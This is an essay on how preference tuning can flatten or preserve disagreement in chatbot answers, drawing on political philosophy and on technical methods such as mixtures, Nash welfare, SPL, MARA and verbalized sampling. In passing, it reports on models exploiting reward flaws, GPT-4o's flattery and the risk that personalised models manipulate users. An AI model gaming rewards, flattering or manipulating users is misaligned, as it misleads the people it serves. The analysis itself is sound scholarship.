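John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that people need to hear opinions they reject. A rejected opinion may be true or, more often, contain part of the truth that the accepted one lacks. Even if the accepted opinion is entirely true, people who never have to defend it come to hold it as a prejudice and gradually forget what it means.

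Mill also thought a student needs to hear opposing arguments from people who believe them and will do their utmost to defend them. Hearing them from his own teachers, with refutations attached, isn't enough. A typical both-sides answer from a chatbot falls short of this standard, because it gives supporters and opponents of car-free streets a paragraph each in the same even tone. An answer that just recommends exemptions falls further short, since it needn't include either side's case.

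Mill thought that in practical matters the truth is largely a question of reconciling opposed views, but that few people are impartial enough to do this well, so the two sides have to fight it out. By his standards, the middle answer may well be correct, but the reader can't tell, because they haven't seen the two sides argue.

Mill also suggested that if an important opinion has no living opponents, people should imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. Chatbots can do this on request, and Jang and colleagues' survey tests suggest that they keep the knowledge they need for it after tuning. The loss therefore falls mainly on users who don't think to ask for the other side.

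The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, goes further than Mill because she doubts argument can settle such disputes at all. She criticizes the followers of Habermas and of the American philosopher John Rawls, who hope that free and equal citizens can reason their way to a consensus. She replies that every consensus is the temporary result of somebody's power and excludes something. Ending a discussion takes a decision that rules out other possibilities, and she thinks whoever makes that decision should never avoid responsibility for it by appealing to general rules.

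That is a fair criticism of a developer who says that a model merely reflects what raters preferred. Raters don't decide which candidates they see or how the developer counts their choices, and the earlier examples showed that both can affect which candidate wins.

Mouffe also warns that too much emphasis on consensus makes citizens apathetic and may drive their passions into conflicts that democratic politics can't manage. She was writing as extreme right-wing parties gained ground in Europe, and she offers little other evidence for the link. Showing that bland chatbots have this effect would take much more evidence.

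Her argument also applies to every alternative. If all answers exclude somebody, so does "expand broadly", which probably excludes more people than "expand with exemptions". She shows that a middle answer is no more neutral than the others. She accepts compromises as "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation", and she wants opponents to treat one another as adversaries who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She even wants a consensus on liberty and equality, as long as people can keep disputing what the words mean. In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, she adds that citizens must be able to choose between real alternatives. A middle answer would meet much of her complaint if it included a list of the alternatives it rejected and of the people who would object.

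### Answers that contradict themselves

Marmor's *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?* (2004) examines legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's principle of legislative integrity, which holds that lawmakers should try to make the whole body of law morally coherent. Dworkin's best-known illustration is a "checkerboard" law. A public is evenly divided over abortion, so the legislature makes it a crime for women born in even years and leaves it legal for women born in odd ones. Each side gets half of what it wants and might prefer this to total defeat, yet almost everyone finds such a law unacceptable. Dworkin concluded that people want the state to act on a single set of principles, and that this demand is separate from fairness or justice. Robert Westmoreland rejects that inference, arguing that integrity isn't the only ground for condemning such unequal treatment.

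On either view, the fault is that the law treats similar people differently for a reason nobody believes in. Closing only the even-numbered streets would have this fault, but expanding car-free streets with exemptions for buses and disabled drivers doesn't, because there are good reasons for the exemptions. A mixture would also have it, because a random draw would determine whether each user is told to support the scheme or oppose it. Dworkin's objection is therefore a better argument against copying the public's disagreement at random than against answering from the middle.

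The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson think it is a mistake to ask for this much coherence. In *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good* (2013), they point out that a deal that gives something to every side will nearly always combine conflicting principles, so anyone who tests deals against a single theory of justice will reject almost all of them. For example, the American Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed loopholes that favoured the wealthy and cut the top tax rates. Liberals wanted the first change but the second offended their principles, and conservatives had the opposite complaints.

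Still, a country can close loopholes and cut rates at the same time. A set of claims that can't all be true is harder to defend, and voting can produce such a set even when every voter's views are consistent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with a court of three judges. Under the law, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

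| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Two of three judges find that there was a contract, and two find that there was a breach. A contract and a breach together make the defendant liable, but two of the judges find that the defendant isn't liable. Each judge has reasoned correctly, but the majority findings contradict each other because a different pair of judges makes up each majority.

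List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, and in another of their examples, premises accepted by a majority support a conclusion that every member rejects. Three people who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each thinks the purchase makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different premise, so all three vote against the purchase, even though every premise has a two-thirds majority.

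If a chatbot's answer had to consist of sentences that most of the owners approve, it would say that the danger is serious, the guard would work, everyone can afford it, and they shouldn't buy it. None of the owners believes all four of these claims, though a reader might take the answer for careful balance.

In ordinary preference tuning, raters compare whole answers and can reject one that contradicts itself. Contradictions are more likely when people approve the parts separately, as they do with statements on Polis. They may also arise across conversations. If a developer tuned a model on the owners' choices at β = 0.1, starting from an indifferent reference model, a two-to-one majority would become odds of 1,024 to 1. In separate chats, the model would agree with each premise 99.9% of the time but almost never recommend the guard. A user would see the contradiction only if they asked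 all four questions. A real model learns from many prompts at once, which might make its answers more consistent than this, but the objective doesn't require consistency.

Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of consistent individual views
- count everybody equally
- apply the same standard to every proposition
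- always give the group a complete set of judgments that is consistent and includes whatever follows from it.

The three judges show why. Each of the propositions "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "there was not both" has two supporters, so a rule that looks only at how many people support a proposition must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group rejects all three, completeness forces it to accept that there was both a contract and a breach, which contradicts its rejection of the first two.

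One way to get a coherent result from majority voting is for people's views to line up. If an odd number of people can stand in a single row so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents, majority voting returns the complete views of the person in the middle. So when opinion divides along a single line from left to right, pooling claims one at a time gives the answer of an actual moderate. When it divides along several lines at once, the pooled answer may be one that nobody holds.

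A group can also avoid contradicting itself by endorsing only what everybody accepts, but it will then have no view on most questions. List and Pettit compare such a group to one in "suspended animation". A lower threshold can also work. With $k$ propositions, support from more than $(k-1)/k$ of the group is enough. Fewer than $1/k$ of the members then dissent from each endorsed proposition, so the dissenters can't add up to the whole group, and at least one person must accept everything it has endorsed. For three propositions, the threshold is two thirds. For the 95 ideas in the public's constitution for Claude, it would be about 98.9%, far above the roughly 85% in each group that was enough for a statement to get in. The vote therefore couldn't rule out conflicts among the public's principles, though there may be none. An answer that met the higher threshold would probably consist of platitudes.

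A group can also vote only on the premises and accept whatever conclusion follows. This keeps its reasoning consistent and can settle hard questions, but the three owners would end up buying a guard that none of them wanted. They might also disagree about which questions are the premises. Finally, the group can give one person the authority to resolve contradictions. A developer does something similar when it writes down how its model should handle contested subjects, giving up some responsiveness to raters for consistency.

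### Yielding in action and trimming an opinion

Philosophy Now's *Margalit and Limits to Political Compromise* says most writers on compromise are ambivalent about it, seeing it as both a possible betrayal of integrity and a way of showing respect. Knowing what a person has compromised resolves some of that ambivalence.

In *On Compromise* (1874), John Morley, an English journalist and Liberal politician who admired Mill, distinguished between forming an opinion, expressing it and putting it into practice. He thought a reformer could legitimately decide not to press for a change because the public wasn't ready for it, as long as the reformer went on saying openly what ought to happen. He considered it illegitimate to pretend to agree with people because they couldn't be persuaded.

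Morley's objection applies to a model's answers even if the model has no opinions. One reply might say that expanding car-free streets with exemptions is the best policy. Another might say that exemptions give the plan its best chance of passing the council, but would mean more noise and less safety. Both recommend the same policy, but if the only reason for recommending it is that people will tolerate it, the first reply wrongly presents that as a judgment about what is best for the streets. Preference tuning can encourage this because it rewards answers that raters like, whatever their reasons. A model can meet the objection by saying whether it recommends a policy as the best one or as the one most likely to pass.

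The objection is strongest when a question has a factually correct answer. If one group of raters believes that a street had 40 accidents last year, another believes it had none, and the true number is 38, an answer of 20 may offend both sides least, but it would be a bad answer to how many accidents there were, however it was labelled.

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit writes about agreements that nobody should make, which he calls rotten compromises. He set out his view in the lectures *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (Margalit, 2006) and later in the book *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*. A rotten compromise establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation that doesn't treat people as human. His examples include the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. According to the book's review in Foreword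 Reviews, he considers the agreement rotten because Hitler signed it, not because of the land Chamberlain gave away or the exclusion of Czechoslovak diplomats from the room.

Rules for pooling preferences can't make this kind of judgment, because they only use how much people like each option. Suppose one camp wants to strip a minority of its citizenship and the other wants the minority to keep it. A proposal to strip half the minority of citizenship lies in the middle, just as 25 car-free streets lies between 10 and 40. A rule with a veto might block the proposal, but only if the raters include members of the minority or people who care enough about them.

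Margalit intends the category to be narrow, and he favours compromise in general. Very few questions people ask chatbots come close to it. His argument supports settling some answers regardless of any vote, which developers already do, but it gives no reason to object to a middle answer about traffic.

### Whose reasons sound reasonable

An answer can represent everyone's position and still leave out how some people argue for theirs. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Iris Marion Young criticises the idea that citizens should set aside their local loyalties and affiliations and look for what they have in common. She argues that in an unequal society, the supposed common good is often the outlook of the people who already have power, so others have more to set aside.

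Lynn Sanders (1997) reaches a similar conclusion in *Against Deliberation*, drawing partly on studies of juries, in which men and people of higher status tended to talk more and have more influence. According to Scudder (2015), both critics think that admitting only rational argument favours those in power, including white men, and shuts out groups that rely on emotional speech or rhetoric. Sanders would give more room to testimony, in which people describe their own experience. Young would add greeting, rhetoric and storytelling, as quoted in *Elements of communicative democracy*, a course page at The Evergreen State College.

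Suppose a resident tells the council that her mother's carer parks outside the door every morning and will have to stop coming if the street closes. A chatbot summarising the debate might write that some residents have raised concerns about accessibility. That summary counts her and records her position correctly, but a reader can no longer tell whether her reason was serious or trivial. None of the measures of variety or position described earlier would detect this loss. Typicality bias would make it more likely, because raters who prefer familiar prose will tend to choose the summary's wording over hers, even if they agree with her.

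There is also a good case for the summary. One story can't show how many residents depend on carers, and powerful people also know how to tell stories. Young accepts this up to a point, since she offers these forms of speech as a supplement to argument. Stating a complaint in general terms may also help the person who made it. But even when a statement moves toward a minority's position, as the Habermas Machine's did after criticism, it can leave out the minority's reasons. A simple safeguard is to tell the model to keep participants' own words, as Konya and colleagues did.

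### What compromise is for

Gutmann and Thompson defend compromise mainly by arguing that people have to compare it with what would happen otherwise. If a divided legislature rejects every deal, the status quo remains, along with whatever changes markets and expiring laws make to it. In 2011, for example, refusing to compromise on the American debt ceiling wouldn't have left the economy as it was. They also argue that bargaining in good faith maintains the respect opponents need to keep governing together. Mill seems to have agreed in practice, since he made deals in Parliament and supported concessions for fairly modest gains.

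Gutmann and Thompson don't recommend compromise everywhere. Candidates and protest movements need to stand firm and set themselves apart from their opponents. So the same person might want a chatbot's help with a fierce speech one day and a workable bylaw the next. A model that defaults to the middle will be wrong for the speech.

Compromise can also take forms other than meeting halfway. Suppose supporters want 40 car-free streets and opponents want 10. They could split the difference at 25, which neither side has any reason to want. They could act only on what they agree about, such as safer crossings near schools. Or someone could invent a better option. If the opponents mainly need to reach a clinic by car and the supporters mainly want a quiet shopping street, a new entrance at the back of the clinic might give both sides nearly everything they wanted.

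Only splitting the difference is bland by design. Common ground can be specific, like the demand for fibre internet in Bowling Green, but Gutmann and Thompson warn that there is seldom enough of it for major legislation. They have more hope for what they call the classic compromise, in which each side gives up something valuable to get something else. For instance, the city could close all 40 streets and pay for free parking at the edge of the centre. Gutmann and Thompson note that political deals rarely split the difference. They also quote the chairmen of a commission on the American budget, who found that more members supported their proposal as it became tougher, because people would accept losses if they saw others accepting them too.

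Multiplying policies can favour a middle position or common ground, but it can't do much to promote an idea that neither policy is likely to produce. If the clinic entrance made up 0.1% of each model's answers in the entrenched pair, it would make up about 0.5% of the pool's. If someone showed raters the idea, they might love it, and tuning would then make it common.

*The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) describes a kind of agreement that requires no compromise. People with opposed religious and moral doctrines all affirm the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. A Catholic might support freedom of worship because faith has to be voluntary, and an atheist because the state should stay out of religion. Neither has moved toward the other's view, and the principle they share is a definite one that many governments have rejected. Rawls contrasts this with a truce,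 or *modus vivendi*, which rests on self-interest and a lucky balance of forces and may collapse when that balance changes.

Rawls means this consensus to cover a society's basic institutions, not everyday policy, and he accepts that it isn't always possible even there. It could support a rule that a chatbot should treat people of all faiths with equal respect, but it wouldn't determine how many streets to close.

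### Where laws and answers differ

The defence of compromise is so strong in politics because a city can have only one rule for a street at a time, and residents who hate the rule still have to obey it. A chatbot's answer binds nobody, and its failure to settle on a single recommendation doesn't keep a bad status quo in place. It can set out several views, argue for any of them on request or give different people different answers. Gutmann and Thompson's best argument therefore gives little support to a middle answer from a chatbot, unless the user is trying to write something that a whole group must accept.

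The same difference weakens some of the objections. A mixture that answers at random isn't nearly as bad as a checkerboard abortion law, because nobody loses a right and anyone who dislikes the answer can ask again. Mill would still object, because a user may hear only one side's case without knowing that the next user will hear the opposite. An Overton-pluralistic reply has the opposite weakness, since it mentions every side without arguing for any. A chatbot would come closest to what Mill wanted by making the best case for each side in turn to the same person.

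Some questions still call for the same answer to everyone, and that answer should come from the evidence, not from a compromise between views. Rawls says that people who disagree can justify their views to each other only if they start from something they all accept, and in practice that includes many facts. If a model gives two neighbours different accident figures for their street based on their inferred politics, they can't have a useful argument. If the evidence is uncertain, the model should tell both neighbours how uncertain it is.

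Equal treatment is another reason for consistency. Two residents with the same disability who ask whether they qualify for a parking exemption should get the same answer, whichever party they support and however they phrase the question. Dworkin wanted something close to this from the law. It requires applying the same rule to everyone, so residents in different circumstances will get different answers. Equal treatment also means helping a supporter and an opponent equally well with their speeches, which is roughly what Anthropic's test of even-handedness measures.

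Safety limits must be the same for all users because the people at risk are usually outside the conversation. Someone who asks how to sabotage cars that break the new rules may sincerely think it justified, but the drivers haven't agreed to it. If the limit varied with users' stated values, anyone could get past it by stating different ones. A veto makes more sense here than for matters of taste, since refusing a request usually harms the user much less than granting it could harm a stranger. However, people disagree about where the limits should be, and a developer can't find a neutral place for them by averaging. Mouffe seems right in this case that whoever draws the line should say that they drew it and defend what it excludes.

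## Ways of combining preferences that keep disagreement

Most requests don't involve safety limits or anyone's rights, so developers can let the answers vary. They can do this when they choose what to show raters, when they turn raters' choices into a policy, or when someone uses the finished model. But varied answers preserve disagreement only if some of them express views that people hold.

### Mixtures and the lost veto

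The most direct method is a mixture, in which a developer tunes one model per group and picks one at random at the start of each conversation, with odds that match the groups' sizes. If 60% of residents support car-free streets and 40% oppose them, the supporters' model handles 60% of conversations. Because one model writes the whole reply, a mixture avoids the muddled sentences that word-by-word averaging can produce.

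A model that gives each view as often as users hold it gets lower average approval than one that always gives the majority view. Suppose 60% of users support the streets, and users approve only of answers that match their own view. A model that always supports the streets pleases 60% of users. A model that supports them in 60% of its answers and opposes them in the rest pleases 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, because users often get the view they disagree with. With an 80–20 split, the figures are 80% and 68%. A developer who compares models by average approval will therefore choose the one that always gives the majority view.

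A mixture also loses the veto that a multiplicative pool gives each group. Suppose a group with 5% of the weight has a model that almost always answers a certain request with dangerous instructions, and everyone else's model never does. The mixture gives the instructions in about 5% of replies, while the pool never gives them. With real models, the veto is only partial. If the small group's model gives the instructions 99% of the time and everyone else's gives them 0.01% of the time, the pool gives them in about 0.02% of replies.

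The pool would have the same effect on a harmless opinion. If the 5% group wanted trams instead of cars, and everyone else's model mentioned trams 0.01% of the time, trams would also appear in only 200 replies in a million, even if the others had never thought of them.

A developer can enforce a safety rule and still preserve each group's share of replies by removing answers that break the rule from each group's model before mixing the models. Suppose the 5% group's model gives dangerous instructions 99% of the time and a harmless minority view the other 1%. Removing the instructions before mixing gives the harmless view 5% of replies, the group's full share, whereas removing them afterwards leaves it with about 0.05%. Either way, somebody has to write the safety rule, because mixing doesn't supply one.

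### Multiplying satisfaction instead of probabilities

Multiplication can preserve variety if it applies to how satisfied each group is with the whole policy. Suppose again that 60% of people value only the answer "for" and 40% value only "against". A policy that says "for" with probability $x$ is a lottery between the two answers. The first group's expected satisfaction is $x$ and the second's is $1-x$. Weighting each group by its size and multiplying gives

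$$W(x)=x^{0.6}(1-x)^{0.4}.$$

Economists call this kind of product Nash welfare, after John Nash, who used a similar one in his theory of bargaining. The best lottery is the one that maximises it. Setting the slope of its logarithm to zero gives $0.6/x = 0.4/(1-x)$, so $x = 0.6$. Each side's answer appears in proportion to its support, and the same holds with more groups of this kind. Average satisfaction, $0.6x+0.4(1-x)$, is instead highest at $x = 1$, where the minority's answer disappears.

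When groups' policies are pooled by multiplication, any group can veto an answer by giving it zero probability. Nash welfare instead multiplies how much each group gets from a policy, so a policy that leaves any group with nothing scores zero. This protects each group from being excluded without letting it veto answers that other groups want. The logarithm also favours groups that have little. For two groups of equal weight, doubling one group's chance of getting an answer it wants from 1% to 2% counts as much as doubling the other's from 40% to 80%.

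Maximising Nash welfare produces varied answers only when no compromise is valued highly enough by both sides. Suppose each side values its own answer at 1, the other side's at 0, and a middle answer at $m$. If $m$ is below 0.5, the best lottery never gives the middle answer. If $m$ is above 0.6, it always does. In between, it mixes the middle answer with the majority's. At $m = 0.55$, for example, it gives the middle answer 89% of the time and the majority's 11%. So a compromise that both sides value at 0.9 replaces the lottery and leaves both better off, while one that they merely tolerate, at 0.4, never appears. Critics of bland answers seem to want something close to this.

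Maximizing Nash welfare requires numbers for how much each group values each reply, which recorded picks don't provide. Multiplying all of a group's values by ten leaves the best lottery unchanged, so people gain nothing by exaggerating all their values equally. But the result depends heavily on which outcome is given a value of zero. If zero means the worst available reply, the 5% group that values only a dangerous answer gets that answer 5% of the time, as in a mixture. If zero means getting no reply, and everyone else considers the dangerous answer a hundred times as bad as a good reply is good, the group's share falls to about 0.05%. Everyone else partly regains a veto, but only because they could report how much harm they saw in the answer.

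### Weighting entropy separately

Slocum and colleagues propose a change to the training objective that needs no new data. The KL penalty does two jobs at once, which becomes clear when it is split into two terms:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-H(\pi)+H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term rewards variety. The second, the cross-entropy, is small when the model's replies are ones the reference model would probably have written. Ordinary tuning gives both the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives them separate weights:

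$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here α is the weight on entropy, not the strength of typicality bias. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$. With two answers, one of which a share $p$ of raters prefers, that becomes

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}.$$

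When α equals β, this is the usual formula, which amplifies majorities. When α is 1, the exponent on $p$ is 1 and the answers appear in proportion to their support, apart from a slight pull towards the reference model. At β = 0.1, if the reference model gave the minority's answer nine times as often as the majority's, an 80–20 split would become 76–24. The table assumes that the reference model gives both answers equally often.

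| Raters preferring an answer | α = 0.1 (ordinary tuning) | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | 88% | 69% | 60% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 94% | 80% |

*Share of the tuned model's replies that give that answer, at β = 0.1.*

With three or more answers, α = 1 gives proportional shares only if people's choices fit the Plackett-Luce model. In the electorate with 45% on each side and 10% in the centre, the middle answer's fitted score is 0.20 higher than the others. At α = 1, the model would give the middle answer 38% of the time and each side's answer 31% of the time. Its replies would be far more varied than under ordinary tuning, which produces the middle answer 79% of the time, but 38% is still nearly four times the share of people who like that answer best.

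SPL resembles raising the sampling temperature, but it flattens the probabilities of whole replies rather than those of each next word. If a higher temperature raises the chance of a nonsensical word from 0.1% to 1% at each step, the chance that a 200-word reply contains none falls from 82% to 13%. Flattening over whole replies preserves their order of likelihood, so replies ranked higher by the model are still more likely.

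Slocum and colleagues tested this with Mistral 7B, a small open model. For the chat test, they sampled 16 replies to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. SPL offered a better trade-off than raising the temperature in all nine pairings. In six, it beat every sampling method they tried, including methods that discard unlikely words before each draw. Quality still fell as α rose, but the replies never became mostly nonsense, even at the highest settings.

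The drawback is clearer in the maths results. On the hard problems in GSM8K, at least one of 128 attempts was correct 58% of the time with SPL, compared with 49% for DPO and 54% for DPO at a higher temperature. But on the easy problems, a single attempt succeeded 34% of the time with DPO and only 22% to 24% with SPL. When the researchers also discarded unlikely words at each step, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on those from MATH, a more difficult set. On multiple-choice tests, SPL made the model's confidence match its accuracy more closely, with little loss of accuracy.

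Only one of the experiments concerned political opinions. The researchers sampled 32 replies to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass and had GPT-4o mini rate how far each reply agreed with the statement. At α = 0.2, SPL's replies varied more than DPO's and about as much as DPO's at a temperature of 1.4. DPO's replies at that temperature often broke down into gibberish, while SPL's stayed readable, though one cited a garbled quotation attributed to the writer Frantz Fanon.

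That test measured how much the model's positions varied, not whether they matched anyone's. At α = 0.2, an 80–20 division would in theory still come out as 99.9 to 0.1. Slocum and colleagues found that the model worked best somewhere between ordinary tuning and the proportional setting, possibly because α = 1 reproduces raters' mistakes as faithfully as their opinions. The formula has been proven to give proportional representation, but there is little evidence so far that a usable chat model can do the same.

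### Raising the reward for rare good answers

Several researchers have tried to restore variety by loosening the KL penalty, replacing it or phasing it out during training. *SAGE* (2026) reports that these changes can widen the range of answers but often make training unstable. The model may then exploit flaws in the reward or do worse on its first attempt.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* leaves the penalty alone and adjusts the rewards, with a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold τ for a good answer. Among the sampled answers that reach it, the method picks the one that the reference model was most likely to write, the anchor $z$, and gives every good answer $y$ a new reward:

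$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Answers below the threshold keep their old rewards. Putting the new reward into the formula for the best policy shows why this works:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $y$, so every good answer is equally likely. The adjustment can be small. If β = 0.01 and the reference model wrote one correct proof a hundred times as often as another, the rarer proof needs a bonus of 0.046.

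In the simplest experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for producing either a 1 or a 2. With the usual penalty, all but one of the training runs settled on a single number, mostly 1. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. In a second experiment, on creative requests, the two versions of MARA produced an average of 4.1 and 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per request, compared with 3.9 and 4.0 for two standard methods. They also scored higher on a reward model not used in training. But measured by embedding distance, their answers were no more varied than those of the standard methods, at about 0.19, and all four methods were below the untuned model's 0.22. In a third experiment, on drug design, MARA found 4% to 12% more molecules that met the target, but their structures were not noticeably more varied.

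None of these experiments involved contested opinions, where equal shares may be the wrong goal. If all three positions on car-free streets passed the threshold with one wording each, each would get a third of the replies, even if half the public held one position and 2% held another. Real positions have many wordings, and since MARA equalises the probabilities of texts, not positions, a position that people can word in more ways would get a larger share. The best answer also becomes no more likely than one that barely passes the threshold, which is less of a problem for correct proofs than for essays.

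Sinha, Elango and Liu, in *Expected Return causes Mode collapse in RL*, divide each answer's reward by its current probability, a method they call inverse probability scaling. This cancels the advantage that common answers have during training. In the earlier example, where "for" and the middle were equally good but "for" started out more common, training now pushes the middle up and leaves "for" where it is, until each has half the replies. More generally, the shares settle in proportion to the rewards. If a developer used each position's public support as its reward, the model would, in theory, reproduce public opinion. They describe the scaled reward as a drop-in replacement for the usual one in methods such as GRPO, which don't train a separate model to estimate how well an answer will do.

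Researchers still disagree about the cause of mode collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes it to the direction of the KL divergence, but GX-Chen and colleagues consider the direction less important than the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because both proposals change the target of training and neither relies on simply reversing the penalty. *Beyond Mode Collapse* builds a new target distribution from a group of sampled answers and trains the model to cover it.

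### Giving raters more to choose from

No training objective can recover preferences that are missing from the data, and the answers sampled for raters seldom reflect traditional or survival values. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the five-country survey, recommend negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely to be included. They do this by asking a model, in a single prompt, for four responses "that represent diverse values".

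The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the prompt named neither value. If each independently sampled answer had the same chance of being traditional, a 15% chance of finding at least one among four would imply about 4% per answer. Reaching 60% would then take about 22 answers, and few raters would read that many for one question.

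Zhang and colleagues then tried four ways of steering a model towards each of the four values, from prompting to reinforcement learning. All four worked better with the new sets, and new sets from one model outperformed independently sampled sets from 21 models. The team used the method behind the new sets to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 of its sets, so researchers can study disagreement directly.

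The method preserves disagreement in the data but does nothing to preserve it in the model. The steering experiments targeted one value at a time, so they don't show what happens when a developer pools everybody's choices. Ordinary tuning at a small β would still amplify the winning answer. More varied sets of answers could even make the winner more moderate. In the flexible-minority example, the middle answer beat "for" only when raters also saw "against".

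The sets also depend on how the model represents diverse values. Two in five sets still contained no traditional answer, and few traditional people may actually give the answers written to represent their values. Having people from each group write or edit some of the candidates would help with both problems, but it would cost much more.

### Asking a tuned model for several answers

Users can recover some variety without further training. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes prompting a model for five responses, each with a probability, sampled at random either from the full distribution or only from responses with probabilities below 0.10. The reasoning is that a tuned model gives the most typical reply to any request. Requesting five jokes about coffee instead of one therefore adds variety, because a typical list contains five different jokes.

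In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the prompt raised embedding-based variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a direct request. On a four-point scale where 4 means very dissimilar, people rated pairs of jokes at 3.0 with the prompt and 1.8 without it, and pairs of poems at 2.4 and 1.9. In a version of Llama 3.1 trained with DPO, direct requests for poems kept 24% of the base model's variety, compared with 67% for verbalized sampling. So the tuned model could still write many of the poems it no longer offered by default, much as GPT-4o could describe opinions it almost never gave.

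Much of the gain comes from asking for a list, with or without probabilities. When the researchers asked questions with many valid answers, such as naming an American state, 100 direct replies covered 10% of the valid answers. Plain lists covered 64%, and lists with probabilities covered 67%. With either kind of list, 96% of the answers were correct, compared with 100% of the direct replies. Adding probabilities made a larger difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 93% of the possible answers and verbalized sampling covered 87%.

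Quality also fell when the researchers asked for too many candidates at once, and the basic prompt lowered it most in smaller models. Larger models gained more variety, and their quality improved when the prompt also asked them to think step by step. Five drafts take longer to generate and read than one. Schaeffer and colleagues' tests are another reason for caution, because rewording prompts didn't clearly produce more distinct ideas.

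A developer could use such a list to build a mixture from a single model, without needing a separate one for each group. The model would write out the main positions with their estimated support, and the developer would then draw one at random. The result would be only as accurate as the estimates, though for survey questions those were much closer to public opinion than the model's own draws. But *Verbalized Sampling* tested creative writing, simulated conversations and factual lists, not political positions, so it is unclear how well this would work for contested questions.

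Other researchers train models to vary their answers on request. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses explicit markers, each calling for a different kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the conversation dataset of the same name, reports that a similar control kept a model trying different solutions during reinforcement learning on maths and code. If each marker stood for a position that people hold, a developer could produce a mixture by choosing a marker at random for each answer, but would again need to decide each position's share.

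### Personalised answers or several views at once

A mixture disappoints many people because its answers don't depend on who is asking. In the 60–40 example, a model that always matched its answer to the user's side could raise approval from 52% to 100%. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist, and reports that personalised models did 15% to 30% better than ordinary ones on LaMP, a benchmark for personalisation.

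Adapting a model to each user takes a manageable amount of computing. A developer can put a user's past conversations or stated preferences in the prompt, or train a small add-on for each user and leave the main model unchanged. Gârbacea cites a system that ran thousands of these add-ons on one graphics processor.

Working out what each user wants is harder. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups, which preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Software clustered the raters by the answers they had chosen, and each cluster got its own reward model. These models matched the raters' choices 68% of the time, compared with 47% for a single reward model, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

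Guessing would be right half the time, so the single model was a weak baseline. The study was also small, with 971 comparisons, and did not train a chat model. The clusters only partly matched the true groups, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, even though the three groups were invented and differed mainly in how long they liked their answers. Real people won't divide so neatly, and someone who likes short answers about cooking may want long ones about a diagnosis.

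A mistake about a matter of taste does little harm, because a user who gets bullet points and dislikes them can say so. There are also few alternatives to personalisation here, since no single reply can be both short and long. Gârbacea considers style, tone, length and level of expertise clearly appropriate to personalise because they mainly affect the person asking.

Facts and safety limits should stay the same for everyone, although a model can explain an accident statistic differently to an engineer and a ten-year-old. Presenting several views on a settled fact is usually a mistake too, because it makes an error look like a reasonable position. When experts disagree, the space each view gets should depend on the evidence for it.

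Contested values are the hardest case. If a model infers users' politics from their wording and is right 80% of the time, 56% of its answers in the 60–40 city will be "for". That is close to the real level of support, but one user in five gets an answer tailored to the other side. If the model always inferred correctly, its answers across the city would match public opinion exactly, with an entropy of 0.67 nats, but each resident would hear only their own side. Giving everyone the same reply that sets out both views has zero entropy across the city, but every reader learns what the other side argues.

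Gârbacea treats filter bubbles and manipulation as serious risks. A model that can predict which arguments will persuade a person can also manipulate them, and one that always agrees with its users gives them little reason to reconsider. GPT-4o's flattery showed how easily user approval can reward constant agreement. Gârbacea would allow personalisation on value-laden topics only with safeguards. Users should be able to see, correct and delete what the system has inferred about them, and should still encounter opposing views.

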